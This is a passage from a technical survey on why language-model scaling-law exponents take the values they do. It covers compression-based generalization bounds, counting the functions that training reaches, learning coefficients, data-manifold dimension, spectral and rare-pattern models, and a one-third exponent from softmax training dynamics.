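Now suppose that the loss after k tokens is E + A P^(-α) + B k^(-β), the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The first two terms cancel. The average of the third over n tokens is B n^(-β)/(1 − β), so

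C ≈ (β/(1 − β)) × B n^(-β).

The complexity per token falls as n^(−β), so the information in the whole model grows as n^(1−β). At β = 0.37 the information grows as n^0.63, so ten times as much text increases it only about fourfold.

The loss curves of the Pythia models gave an estimated code length of 6 × 10^5 × √P bits for a model with P weights, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent of one half. For 5 billion weights, this is 42 billion bits, about twice the length of a 4-bit code. But the estimate grows more slowly with P and should become shorter than the 4-bit code at 20 to 30 billion weights.

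In the bound, the term C ln V then falls like n^(-β) and the smoothing term √(2C) like n^(-β/2). The smoothing term falls more slowly, so for large n the bound on the gap falls like n^(-β/2). Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss would remove the smoothing term. The gap would then shrink at the same rate as the data term of the scaling law and could be part of that term.

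With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a rough calculation at 100 billion tokens gives a data term of 0.20 nats, a C of about 0.12, and a total of about 1.7 for the two complexity terms. The bound on the gap is therefore more than eight times the loss that further data could remove. The smoothing term exceeds the other complexity term only beyond roughly 20 trillion tokens. After that, halving the bound takes about 42 times as much data.

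### How much the argument explains

The subtraction is not rigorous, because an upper limit on the information in the model requires a lower limit on the number of bits needed to encode the text once the model is known. The finished model's loss gives only an upper limit on that number, since another code might use fewer bits.

The size of the estimate is also uncertain. The Pythia fit implies about 0.29 nats per token for 5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, two and a half times the 0.12 from the formula. Part of the difference may arise because the formula describes the final losses of separate runs, not the course of a single run.

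A deeper limitation is that the derivation assumes the power law, and it works for any β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the information would grow like n^0.9 and the complexity per token would fall like n^(-0.1). Even if the excess loss did not follow a power law and fell only like 1/ln k, the average loss minus the final loss would still shrink, roughly like 1/(ln n)². The argument can therefore explain why the gap stays small in any run whose loss levels off, but not why β is 0.37 rather than 0.1 or 0.9. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the training curve could have had a different shape and that their argument does not explain why the complexity is low.

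Covering-number theory gives the same growth rate. In a class with entropy ε^(-p), the balance nε² = ln N(ε) implies that n examples can identify about n^(p/(2+p)) nats of information about the true function. Since β = 2/(2+p) for such a class, this is n^(1−β). The theory derives β from the class, whereas the loss-curve argument derives the information from a measured β.

The argument also concerns only the gap, which is the smaller part of the excess loss in single-pass training.

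### A rigorous code from self-generated text

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the loss-curve estimate with a valid code. Prequential coding is wasteful because it reproduces the exact training text, so the code length includes the irreducible loss on every token even when the predictor is perfect. The receiver needs only some text of the same quality to rebuild a good model.

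In this method, the sender and receiver hold identical copies of a "student" model, which generates a long list of candidate batches from shared random numbers. The sender also has a "teacher" model trained on real text. The sender picks a candidate so that the choice follows the teacher's distribution, and sends only the candidate's position in the list. Both sides then train their copies of the student on that batch.

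Each message takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, plus a small overhead. If the two models agree, the message takes almost no bits, however random the text. In tests on transformers with 100 million weights, the messages took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding.

Sending a model this way would be impossibly slow, because the sender would have to search a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the length of the message, but a bound requires only that the code exists. To find the code's length, Qiu and colleagues trained the student on samples drawn directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

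Compute-optimal language models compressed to about 1 bit per weight, and the resulting bounds were tighter than those for an ideal 4-bit code that loses no accuracy. At exactly 1 bit, C is 0.035, and the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to 0.64 nats, compared with 2.03 for a 4-bit code. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts web text character by character, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats, while guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.6 nats.

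The bound on the gap now fell as models grew. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per weight decreased as a power of the model's size. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss. Finzi and colleagues had predicted this trend from loss curves, and it has now been shown with a code that meets the theorem's conditions. The largest model had about a billion weights, so the claim that the gap vanishes with scale remains an extrapolation. The bound also applies only to the student, not to the ordinary model that developers would train.

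The method is probably too pessimistic about repeated data. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, because the code then grew faster than the training loss fell. Repetition did no such harm in most of Chai and Xiong's comparisons. The code never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets what it learned, and Qiu and colleagues consider this the main inefficiency to remove.

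*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting concepts instead of bits. If a simplified version of the model uses P concepts from a dictionary of m, the complexity term is P ln(em/P), which is about 5,600 nats for 1,000 concepts out of 100,000. The bound on test loss also includes the loss from replacing the model with the simplified version. Because the complexity term counts only the choice of concepts, the union bound requires a dictionary that does not depend on the sample. The term leaves out what the model learned in order to form the concepts, much as a code length leaves out what was learned from training data used to design the code.

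Description lengths also vary with the data, as the measured exponents do. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. The random and repeating strings gave very short codes, images much longer ones, and text the longest. If a theory could predict from the data alone that the code grows like n^(1−β), it would also predict β. Qiu and colleagues measure that growth from trained models, as do Finzi and colleagues, but neither group derives it.

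## Estimating the complexity of the functions that training reaches

Researchers can measure how many bits it takes to describe one trained network. To predict the exponent β, they would need to know the complexity of all the functions that training can produce from a given kind of data, which is harder to determine. Nobody has calculated this for a practical network, so theorists use substitutes.

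### The open problem

For a fixed data distribution, architecture and training procedure (including the random initialisation, optimiser and stopping rule), training on n examples produces a random function, because the sample and the random seed vary from run to run. Let N(ε, n) be the smallest number of functions such that, with 99% probability, the trained network lies within ε of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference between outputs on new inputs from the same distribution. The open problem is how fast ln N(ε, n) grows as ε shrinks and as n increases.

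The worst-case count for a network of fixed size does not depend on the data, the optimiser or n. The 99% condition matters because random initial weights could, with tiny probability, take almost any values, so a count that included every possible run could be nearly as large as the worst-case one.

Suppose ln N(ε, n) grew like n^a ε^(-p). Setting it equal to nε², as for a fixed class, would give

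excess loss ∝ n^(-2(1−a)/(2+p)).

With a = 0, this is the exponent 2/(2 + p) for a fixed class. For p = 3, the exponent would be 0.40 with a = 0 and 0.32 with a = 0.2. No general theorem guarantees this balance for a set of functions that depends on the training procedure. The set must also contain a function close to the true one. If training always produced the same function, the set would have zero entropy at every ε, but that function's predictions could still be wrong.

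### Obstacles to counting

Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10^2567 equivalent arrangements. The logarithm of that number is about 5,900 nats, or 0.006 nats for each of the layer's million weights. The worst-case entropy of a 60-layer network of this width is about 419 nats per weight. Any large reduction in this entropy must therefore come from weight changes that barely alter the outputs on real data, and no formula gives its size.

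The estimated complexity depends on which inputs are considered. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied a small network that reads handwritten digits. Several pixels played no part in any validation image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the results on those images. A count over all possible inputs would treat these settings as different functions. Researchers know the distribution of photographs or text only through samples, so they can estimate the distance between two given networks but cannot derive the distances across a whole set of networks.

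No one can describe the set of functions that training reaches, either. Gradient descent defines it only through many successive updates that depend on the data, and each complete run produces one member of the set.

The relevant ε also shrinks as n grows. For networks of fixed size, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best tolerance for the loss is of order 1/n. This result comes from balancing accuracy against description length, and the same kind of balance sets the rate for a fixed class. A count at one ε and one n therefore cannot determine β, which depends on how the count changes with both.

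### What sampling can prove

An obvious experiment is to train many networks and measure the distances between them. If we train 1,000 networks on fresh samples and every two are more than 2ε apart, they form a packing. Any ε-cover of the functions that training reaches then needs at least 1,000 elements, so the entropy at tolerance ε is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. We would get the same result whether the true entropy was 20 nats or 20 billion.

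Training ten times as many networks raises the proven entropy by only 2.3 nats, and proving 100 nats would take about 3 × 10^43 networks. The absence of near-duplicates gives slightly more information, as in the birthday problem. If all the functions were equally likely, 1,000 runs without a match would imply, with 95% confidence, at least about 170,000 functions, or 12 nats.

Using the distances between pairs of networks does not solve the problem either. A thousand networks form about 500,000 pairs. If the set had 100 dimensions, halving ε would make pairs within ε of each other about 10^30 times rarer, so a sample of this size could not show how their number changes with ε.

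The numbers needed are probably far larger. Finzi and colleagues' loss-curve estimate for a model with 5 billion weights corresponds to 29 billion nats. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimated the probability of drawing a trained network at random from the distribution of its initial weights. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, they put the chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of its predictions at about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a negative log probability of about 830 million nats.

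To estimate this, Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in random directions until the KL divergence from the trained model exceeds the limit, and convert the distances into a volume. The volume depends on each distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so a few very flat directions contain nearly all of it. A simple random sample misses them and gives a volume too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Oversampling flat directions improves the estimate. Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely, so the true number of nats is probably lower than 830 million. That figure is also 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits computers usually use to store one.

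If each function that training can reach takes up at least a share v of the initial distribution, and these regions do not overlap, there are at most 1/v such functions. The volume therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy, while sampling gives a lower bound. Even if the measured volume were typical of all runs, a thousand distinct runs of this Pythia model would only place the entropy between 7 nats and 830 million nats.

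The estimated volumes shrank as language models trained, and networks that had overfitted occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalised well. These comparisons support using volume as a measure of complexity, but they do not yield a prediction of β, which would require volumes for networks trained with many different sample sizes.

### How likely a random network is to fit the data

Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid counting functions altogether. They ask how likely a network with random weights is to label all n training examples correctly. Statisticians call this probability the marginal likelihood, P(S), where S is the training set. Its negative logarithm plays the role of a description length, but it covers all the functions that fit the data at once, so many equivalent weight settings make it smaller. The bound applies to a learner that draws random networks until one fits the training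 set perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and 1 − γ over the draw,

−ln(1 − test error) < (ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ))/(n − 1).

For example, if n is 10,000, −ln P(S) is 1,000 nats and δ and γ are both 0.05, the test error is below 9.7%. If the labels are coin flips and a random network is equally likely to produce any labelling, −ln P(S) is 10,000 × ln 2, and the bound is about 50%, which is the error rate of guessing.

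P(S) also determines the learning curve of this learner. When one more example arrives, P(S) falls by a factor of one minus the learner's chance of getting that example wrong. So −ln P(S) increases by roughly the current test error, and its total is roughly the area under the learning curve. If the error falls like b n^(-β), with β between 0 and 1, then

−ln P(S)/n ≈ b n^(-β)/(1 − β).

Under mild conditions, the bound therefore has the same exponent as the error and is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 1.43 for β = 0.3. P(S) depends only on the architecture, the initial weights and the training set, so in principle it can predict β without training, whereas prequential coding needs the losses from a training run.

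Valle-Pérez and Louis tested this on 19 architectures and five image datasets: three of handwritten characters, one of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They merged the classes of each dataset into two and trained every network until it made no errors on its training set. The measured exponents clustered by dataset and correlated well with the bound's exponents. The fully connected network had an unusual exponent on two datasets, which the bound reproduced. The bound matched the order of the exponents better than their values.

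The theory gives a second way to estimate the exponent, using a single sample size, since the ratio of bound to error should be 1/(1 − β). For example, a bound of 20% and an error of 14% would imply β = 0.3. These estimates also correlated with the measured exponents. Both the bound and the error rose as the researchers corrupted more labels, and the bound generally ranked architectures in the right order.

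Several approximations lie between the theorem and these results:

- The theorem covers the learner that draws random networks, not gradient descent. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which gradient descent finds functions with similar probabilities. Their bound cannot detect the effect of changing the optimiser.
- They calculated P(S) for infinitely wide networks. With random weights, the outputs of such a network on the n training images follow a joint normal distribution, and P(S) is the probability that all n outputs have the right sign. Lavie and colleagues note that in this limit the internal representations barely change during training, while practical networks often operate far from it and learn new features, which can substantially reduce the data they need.
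- No exact formula gives the probability of n correct signs. The approximation they used appears to have a systematic error that itself follows a power law, so it can distort the exponent.
- The method requires two classes and zero training error, which excludes language models.

The calculation takes time proportional to n³, which limits it to about 100,000 examples. A billion examples would take 10^12 times as much computation.

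The bound's exponent is a stronger result than a fitted scaling law because it does not come from fitting test errors. But Valle-Pérez and Louis calculated the bound separately for each training set, at the sizes where they measured the error, and did not use small samples to forecast β at larger ones.

In later work, Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample functions exactly as the random learner would, and they show in a simple model that the two differ on small scales. They favour a weaker claim, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the surrounding neighbourhood. If this holds only approximately, P(S) could still give the right exponent, because a constant factor in the number of nats would not change the exponent, although a mismatch that grew with n would.

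### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which different weight settings give the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Take the weight settings whose loss is within t of the minimum. As t goes to zero, their volume shrinks like

t^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving a small t therefore takes λ more bits to specify the weights. The examples below have two weights, u and v, and are from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, and Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

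| Loss above the minimum | Volume within t | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | t | 1 |
| (u + v)² | t^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | t^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the second row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount has no effect, so only one direction counts toward λ. λ is P/2 if the data determine all P weights, and every redundancy among the weights lowers it.

A Bayesian learner averages over all weight settings according to how well they fit. With n examples, it can resolve differences in loss of about 1/n. The share of weights within that tolerance of the lowest loss is n^(-λ), which takes λ ln n nats to specify. For large n, one more example adds about λ/n nats, which is the learner's excess log loss on that example. For a coin of unknown bias, λ is 1/2, so the excess is about 1/(2n).

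If λ is fixed, the exponent is 1. An exponent β below 1 requires the effective λ to grow like n^(1−β). With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, limited data adds 0.20 nats per token to a language model's loss at 100 billion tokens. If this increase equaled λ/n, λ would be 20 billion. A network with 10 billion weights cannot have a λ above 5 billion, so λ/n does not describe its single-pass training.

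Urdshals and colleagues describe one way λ can grow. Given n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of n times the loss plus λ ln n. If one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a λ that is 1,000 higher, the learner prefers the simpler one up to about 1.4 million examples and the more accurate one after that. A long series of such switches could produce a power law. Its exponent would depend on how much each increase in λ reduces the loss, which the theory does not determine.

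Exact values of λ are rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still concerned with limits for networks of only three layers, and mentions cases in which an earlier formula is far from the known value. For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate a local version of λ around the trained weights. They let the weights wander under small random steps, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point, and compute

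λ ≈ (n/ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

The estimates were accurate for networks without nonlinearities, which have a known formula for λ, up to 100 million weights. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, even when the training loss was zero. Lau and colleagues could not check the absolute values for this classifier because its true λ is unknown. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the local coefficient also requires choosing the radius of a neighbourhood, and that the coefficient of a region is the smallest one within it.

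Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Over long stretches of training, the estimate rose linearly with the number of rounding levels per weight that a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats (R² of 0.98 or higher). This suggests that λ reflects how compressible a model is. However, both quantities rise steadily during training, and two unrelated quantities that did so could show a similar fit.

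The size of the estimates is a more serious problem. They were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues list them as unrealistic. At 100 billion tokens, a λ of 500 would give an excess loss of 5 × 10^(-9) nats. Their theory also implies that a model with 6.9 billion weights would need less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight to stay within 0.5 nats, but rounding each weight to one of just two levels takes one bit per weight.

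The cause is probably the estimator's setting. For stability, Urdshals and colleagues replaced the factor n/ln n with 30. With that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss during sampling was 3.3 nats higher than at the start, so the weights had moved far from any working model. An estimate in the billions would require a rise of tens of millions of nats.

Ji and colleagues found the same difficulty in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. The standard method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the pull and not the loss. They therefore restricted the steps to a region in which the predictions stay the same, and changed one component of the network at a time. Where the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, the estimate has an exact form:

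½ × the sum over all directions of τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ),

where μ is the curvature in each direction, r the typical size of a step and τ the factor that multiplies the loss. A direction counts as one half if its curvature is well above 1/(τr²) and as almost nothing if it is well below.

This formula suggests how λ could yield an exponent. If τ grows in proportion to n, more directions pass the threshold as n increases. If the i-th largest curvature falls like i^(-s), with s above 1, the number of directions that pass grows like n^(1/s) and the excess loss of a Bayesian learner falls like n^(-(1−1/s)). An exponent of 0.37 would require s of about 1.6. Ji and colleagues measured the curvatures of all 144 components at 154 stages of training to learn when particular computations form, but they used a bracket-matching task. They found a moderate correlation (0.51) between changes in curvature and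 changes in a component's effect on the predictions.

None of these studies reports a prediction of β, at any sample size. They compare λ with compressibility, regularisation and the formation of circuits.

### Dimensions of features and weights

Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska (2021), in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, describe the capacity measures of learning theory as unattainable for deep networks. This is accurate for the set of functions that training reaches, but too strong for the worst-case count. They replace the count with the assumptions that the network fits its training data perfectly and that its chance of misclassifying a new example is proportional to the distance to the nearest training example, up to a maximum distance. They measure distance in the space of features, the numbers the network computes just before its final output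 layers.

If the features have d dimensions, the error then shrinks like the distance between neighbouring examples, as n^(-1/d). To measure d, Bisla and colleagues insert a narrow layer that squeezes the features into fewer dimensions, retrain the network briefly, and look for the narrowest layer that leaves accuracy unchanged. They cite other measurements of d as low as 2 for CIFAR-10 and for a small version of ImageNet. The exponent 1/d is 0.5 for two dimensions, 0.33 for three and 0.1 for ten.

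Bisla and colleagues report that their estimates match the measured error on several benchmark tasks. An advantage of their method is that it derives the exponent from d instead of fitting it to the learning curve. But measuring d requires a network already trained on the task, and forecasting the error for larger samples also requires d to stay the same as n grows. The estimate also leaves out the data needed to learn the features. Distances between raw photographs shrink far more slowly than n^(-1/2), so most of what the network learned from the data may lie in the features.

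Another measure restricts the weights instead of the features. Researchers train a network within a random low-dimensional plane, as Lotfi and colleagues did with their image classifiers, and look for the smallest dimension that reaches a given performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case from fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model for a new task) in which 200 adjustable numbers were enough to bring a language model with 335 million weights to 90% of its full performance.

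For the open problem, a plane of dimension D gives an entropy of about D ln(1/ε), which yields only the classical exponents as long as D is fixed. A smaller exponent would require D to grow as the target loss falls. The fine-tuning result gives D at one level of performance, for a model that had already learned most of what it knows about language, and Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this result relates to the complexity of the full pretrained model.

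## Explanations of the exponent from data and from training

Nobody can yet count the functions that training reaches, so some theorists derive the exponent β from something easier to describe. Most of their theories use a property of the data, such as its dimension or the frequency of its rare patterns, while others use the training process. If the theories based on training are right about language models, β is not a statistical rate and no covering number would predict it.

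### Low-dimensional data

Even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values, but most combinations of them look like noise and never occur in practice. If real photographs vary in only d independent ways, such as lighting, position and pose, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. The number d is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

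Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argued that a network uses additional weights to divide the d-dimensional surface on which the data lie into smaller cells. Covering the surface takes about h^(-d) cells of side h. If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its error is of order h² and its squared error is of order h⁴. If the number of cells is proportional to the number of weights P, then h is of order P^(-1/d) and the loss falls as P^(-4/d).

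Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the idea to the amount of data. Since the distance to the nearest training example shrinks like n^(-1/d), a network that fits its training examples exactly and is nearly linear between them has

β = 4/d.

Their theorem guarantees an exponent of only 1/d, for functions that change at a limited rate. The exponent 4/d is an estimate for smooth functions, and it equals 0.5 when d = 8. By that estimate, the exponents 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to language models would correspond to about 14 and 11 dimensions.

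The argument assumes a network much larger than its dataset. For a small network with plentiful data, Bahri and colleagues predict that the loss approaches its limit at the classical fast rate of 1/n, whatever the data. Networks with about 1,000 weights followed that rate closely on several standard datasets.

In experiments with artificial data, the exponents for both data and model size closely matched the formula 4/d. A randomly chosen "teacher" network labelled the inputs and a "student" network learned from them, so the researchers could set d directly. Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on real image datasets as "less clear".

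Sharma and Kaplan estimated d for real data from the distances between neighbouring examples in a network's last hidden layer. The journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), compares these estimates with exponents for model size, not for data. For language models, Sharma and Kaplan could give only a lower bound on d. The exponent to be explained was 0.076, which requires a d of about 53, but it came from a fit without a floor on the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later included a floor and found 0.34, which requires a d of about 12.

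*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the manifold explanation was tested on some small datasets and that there are at least three competing explanations. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories carry over to language models.

One difficulty is that the estimate 4/d assumes exact labels, whereas the next word of a text is partly random. For noisy data and functions with two derivatives, Stone's rate on a d-dimensional surface is 4/(4 + d). An exponent of 0.37 then implies about 7 dimensions, rather than the 11 implied by 4/d.

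Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to infer the dimension of the data from a fitted exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted a β of about 0.54 to models of molecules and inferred that the data have a low dimension, which by the formula is at least 7.4. This interprets the exponent but does not test the theory.

### Targets built from simpler functions

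Even if the data fill many dimensions, the target may depend on them in a simple way. For example, whether a photograph shows a cat does not depend on where the cat is in the picture, so a network could compute a few features that ignore position and decide from those. The target is then a composition, h(g(x)), in which g reduces many inputs to a few features and h computes the answer from them.

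Suppose g turns 15 inputs into 3 and has eight derivatives, while h has only two. The composition also has only two derivatives, so a method that exploits only smoothness gets Stone's exponent for 15 inputs, 4/(4 + 15) = 0.21. In *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2025) proved that deep networks can do better. They studied chains of shallow networks with wide hidden layers and narrow connections between them. The covering number of each shallow network depends on the size of its weights, not its width. The entropies of the shallow networks then add up, as in the layer-by-layer argument of Bartlett and colleagues.

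If g has s₁ derivatives and d₁ inputs, and h has s₂ derivatives and d₂ inputs, the predicted exponent for the squared error is the smallest of

1/2, 2s₁/(2s₁ + d₁) and 2s₂/(2s₂ + d₂).

In the example these are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.57, so β is 1/2 instead of 0.21. The harder of the two parts sets the rate. If g also had only two derivatives, the composition would not help and the exponent would be 0.21 again.

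Jacot and colleagues tested this on artificial targets that map 15 inputs to 3 values and then to 20 outputs. Deep networks had steeper learning curves than shallow networks and kernel methods, and the advantage was greatest when h was hard to learn. The exponents also shifted where the theory predicted, as the harder part changed from g to h. The calculated bound was about 10 million times the error, but its slope roughly matched the measured one. The slope also matched on MNIST and on WESAD, a collection of recordings from wearable sensors.

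That is a better result than Nagarajan and Kolter obtained for older norm-based bounds, which rose as data were added. Training may be one reason, since Jacot and colleagues penalised large weights. They recommend training until the weights stop shrinking, because the random initial weights otherwise inflate the bound. They also limit how much each part of the network stretches its inputs, whereas the older bounds multiply the spectral norms of the layers.

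The theorem describes the network with the lowest penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find. Predicting β for photographs or text would also require knowing the smoothness and dimensions of g and h, which are unknown. The covering bound caps β at 1/2 for every target, so a smaller β must come from a part of the target that is hard to learn.

### The spectrum of the data

In kernel regression, the data and the kernel together define a list of independent components, ordered by strength. The strengths are the eigenvalues of the kernel, and the whole list is its spectrum. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(-b), with b above 1, and the i-th component of the target has a variance of the same size. From n examples without noise, a learner can determine roughly the first n components. The error is what remains, the sum of i^(-b) over all i above n, which gives

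β = b − 1.

Bahri and colleagues derived this result and confirmed it on versions of MNIST with random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer is trained.

Noise lowers the exponent because each component the learner estimates adds an error of order 1/n. Estimating k components gives a total error of order k^(-(b−1)) + k/n. This is smallest when k is of order n^(1/b), so β becomes (b − 1)/b. With b = 1.4, the exponent is 0.40 without noise and 0.29 with it.

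Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, present a more general formula as an explanation of neural scaling:

β = 2r/(2r + 1/b).

Here r measures how strongly the target concentrates on the leading components. A penalty of size t on the learned function suppresses components whose eigenvalues are below t. This adds an error of order t^(2r) and leaves t^(-1/b) components to estimate, each of which adds an error of 1/n. Choosing t to minimize the total error gives the formula. Bi and Calhoun write the eigenvalues as i^(-1/b), but the formula requires i^(-b). The underlying bound comes from Caponnetto and De Vito (2007).

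*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that for a standard family of kernels on a d-dimensional surface, b equals 2m/d, where m measures the smoothness of the kernel. If the target has s derivatives, r is s/(2m), and the formula becomes Stone's 2s/(2s + d). A lower dimension therefore speeds up learning by making the spectrum steeper.

Bi and Calhoun also prove that the component with the flattest spectrum eventually sets the exponent for a mixture of datasets, even if that slowly learned component is a small share of the data. In their experiments with artificial data, rotating and rescaling the features left the slope unchanged, and making successive examples more similar raised the error but not the slope. They extend the formula to transformers by assuming that a transformer's kernel has a power-law spectrum, which a theory of language models would need to establish.

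Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, object to explaining power laws by the data alone. If that explanation were right, different architectures trained on the same dataset should show similar power laws, and the studies they cite found that they do not. Their objection concerns the spectra of matrices inside trained networks, whereas Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves and found that β barely varied between network designs, which supports the data-based explanation. But a network changes its features as it learns, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. The spectrum of the features before training may therefore give the wrong exponent.

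Training time can take the place of sample size in this theory. Gradient descent learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. After a training time τ, it has learned those with eigenvalues above about 1/τ, which are the first τ^(1/b) components. The remaining error is of order τ^(-(b−1)/b), the same exponent as for noisy data. A power law in the data can thus produce a power law in the number of updates, even with unlimited examples.

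### Rare patterns

Hutter built the simplest model he could find with arbitrary exponents. Each example is an item from an endless list, such as a word, together with a fixed label. The learner memorises the labels it has seen and fails on any new item. If item i has probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is the chance that the next item is new:

error = sum over i of θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^n.

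Now let θᵢ be proportional to i^(-a), with a above 1. The learner has probably seen every item with a probability above 1/n, which means the first n^(1/a) items on the list. The total probability of all items beyond rank k is of order k^(-(a−1)), so

β = (a − 1)/a.

For a = 1.4, the exponent is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, close to the 0.28 of Hoffmann and colleagues. With ten times as much data, the learner gets 5.2 times as far down the list and its error falls by 48%. Halving the error takes 11 times as much data. To match the refitted exponent of 0.37, a would have to be 1.59.

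The power law requires a long tail of probabilities. If the list is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially, and if the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, β is 1. Hutter also found that a single learning curve from this model becomes noisier relative to its height as n grows, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many runs.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, extend the argument from memorised items to "patterns" of any kind. They assume that patterns contribute to the loss independently and that the network learns frequent ones first. If the network must see a pattern m times to learn it, instead of once, it behaves as if it had n/m examples. The exponent stays the same, but with a = 1.4 and m = 10 the loss is about twice as high at every n.

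They also derive an exponent for model size. If a network with P weights can store about P^γ patterns, with γ at most 1, the loss falls like P^(-γ(a−1)). Matching the two exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 for weights and 0.28 for data, requires a γ of about 0.85. This is within the allowed range, but the fit is weak evidence because it uses two adjustable constants to match two numbers.

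Zhao and Ren separate how often a pattern occurs from how much it matters. If frequency falls like i^(-a) and the loss from not knowing the pattern falls like i^(-w), then

β = (w − 1)/a.

With a = 1.4, β is 0.43 if w is 1.6 and only 0.14 if w is 1.2.

None of these theories identifies the patterns. Single words are poor candidates, because their frequencies follow Zipf's law with a close to 1, and the formula then gives a β close to 0. Until someone can list the patterns in a text and measure their frequencies independently, a only restates the measured β. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* offers a more testable account, because it links the exponent to the length of context that a dataset is large enough to support. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, object that its data analysis leaves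 out the irreducible loss.

### Softmax and the exponent one third

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The more the logits differ, the more probability goes to the top token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that learning sharply peaked probabilities through softmax is slow regardless of the data.

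They studied a single layer that turns 32 inputs into logits for 128 classes. A fixed teacher of the same design supplies the correct probabilities, and the student's weights start at zero. The student soon points in the teacher's direction, and from then on its logits mainly grow. Let g be the typical size of the student's logits, and let the teacher's be much larger. The exponent follows in three steps:

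- The student is unsure only when its two highest logits nearly tie, with a difference of about 1 or less. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/g, so the loss is too.
- The slope of 1/g has size 1/g², so gradient descent increases g at a rate proportional to 1/g².
- This means that g³ grows in proportion to the training time τ. Hence g grows like τ^(1/3), and the loss falls like τ^(-1/3).

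Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. In a single pass over the data with a fixed type of schedule, τ is roughly proportional to n, which gives β = 1/3.

The student's loss falls slowly because the gradient shrinks, not because examples are scarce. The teacher supplies exact probabilities, so in principle 32 inputs are enough to calculate all of its weights that matter. A covering number for this class of 4,096 weights would suggest much faster learning.

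In simulations, the loss followed a power law when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked and fell much faster when they were nearly uniform. The exponent stayed near 1/3 when the inputs had power-law structure, when the network had more layers, and when the task was classifying MNIST digits. With a penalty on large weights, the loss still fell like τ^(-1/3) although g had almost stopped growing. The derivation does not cover that case, and Liu and colleagues attribute the continued decrease to slow rotation of the weights.

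They then fitted a power law plus a floor to published intermediate versions of the Pythia language models. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for models of different sizes coincided once the floors were subtracted. The OLMo models, another open series, behaved similarly.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore concluded that the main bottleneck is probably in attention, which also uses softmax. In a small model with one softmax inside and one at the output, the loss fell like τ^(-1/3) whenever at least one had to learn sharp probabilities. In the largest Pythia model, the logits of some attention heads kept growing like τ^(1/3) late in training, while those of the output layer did not.

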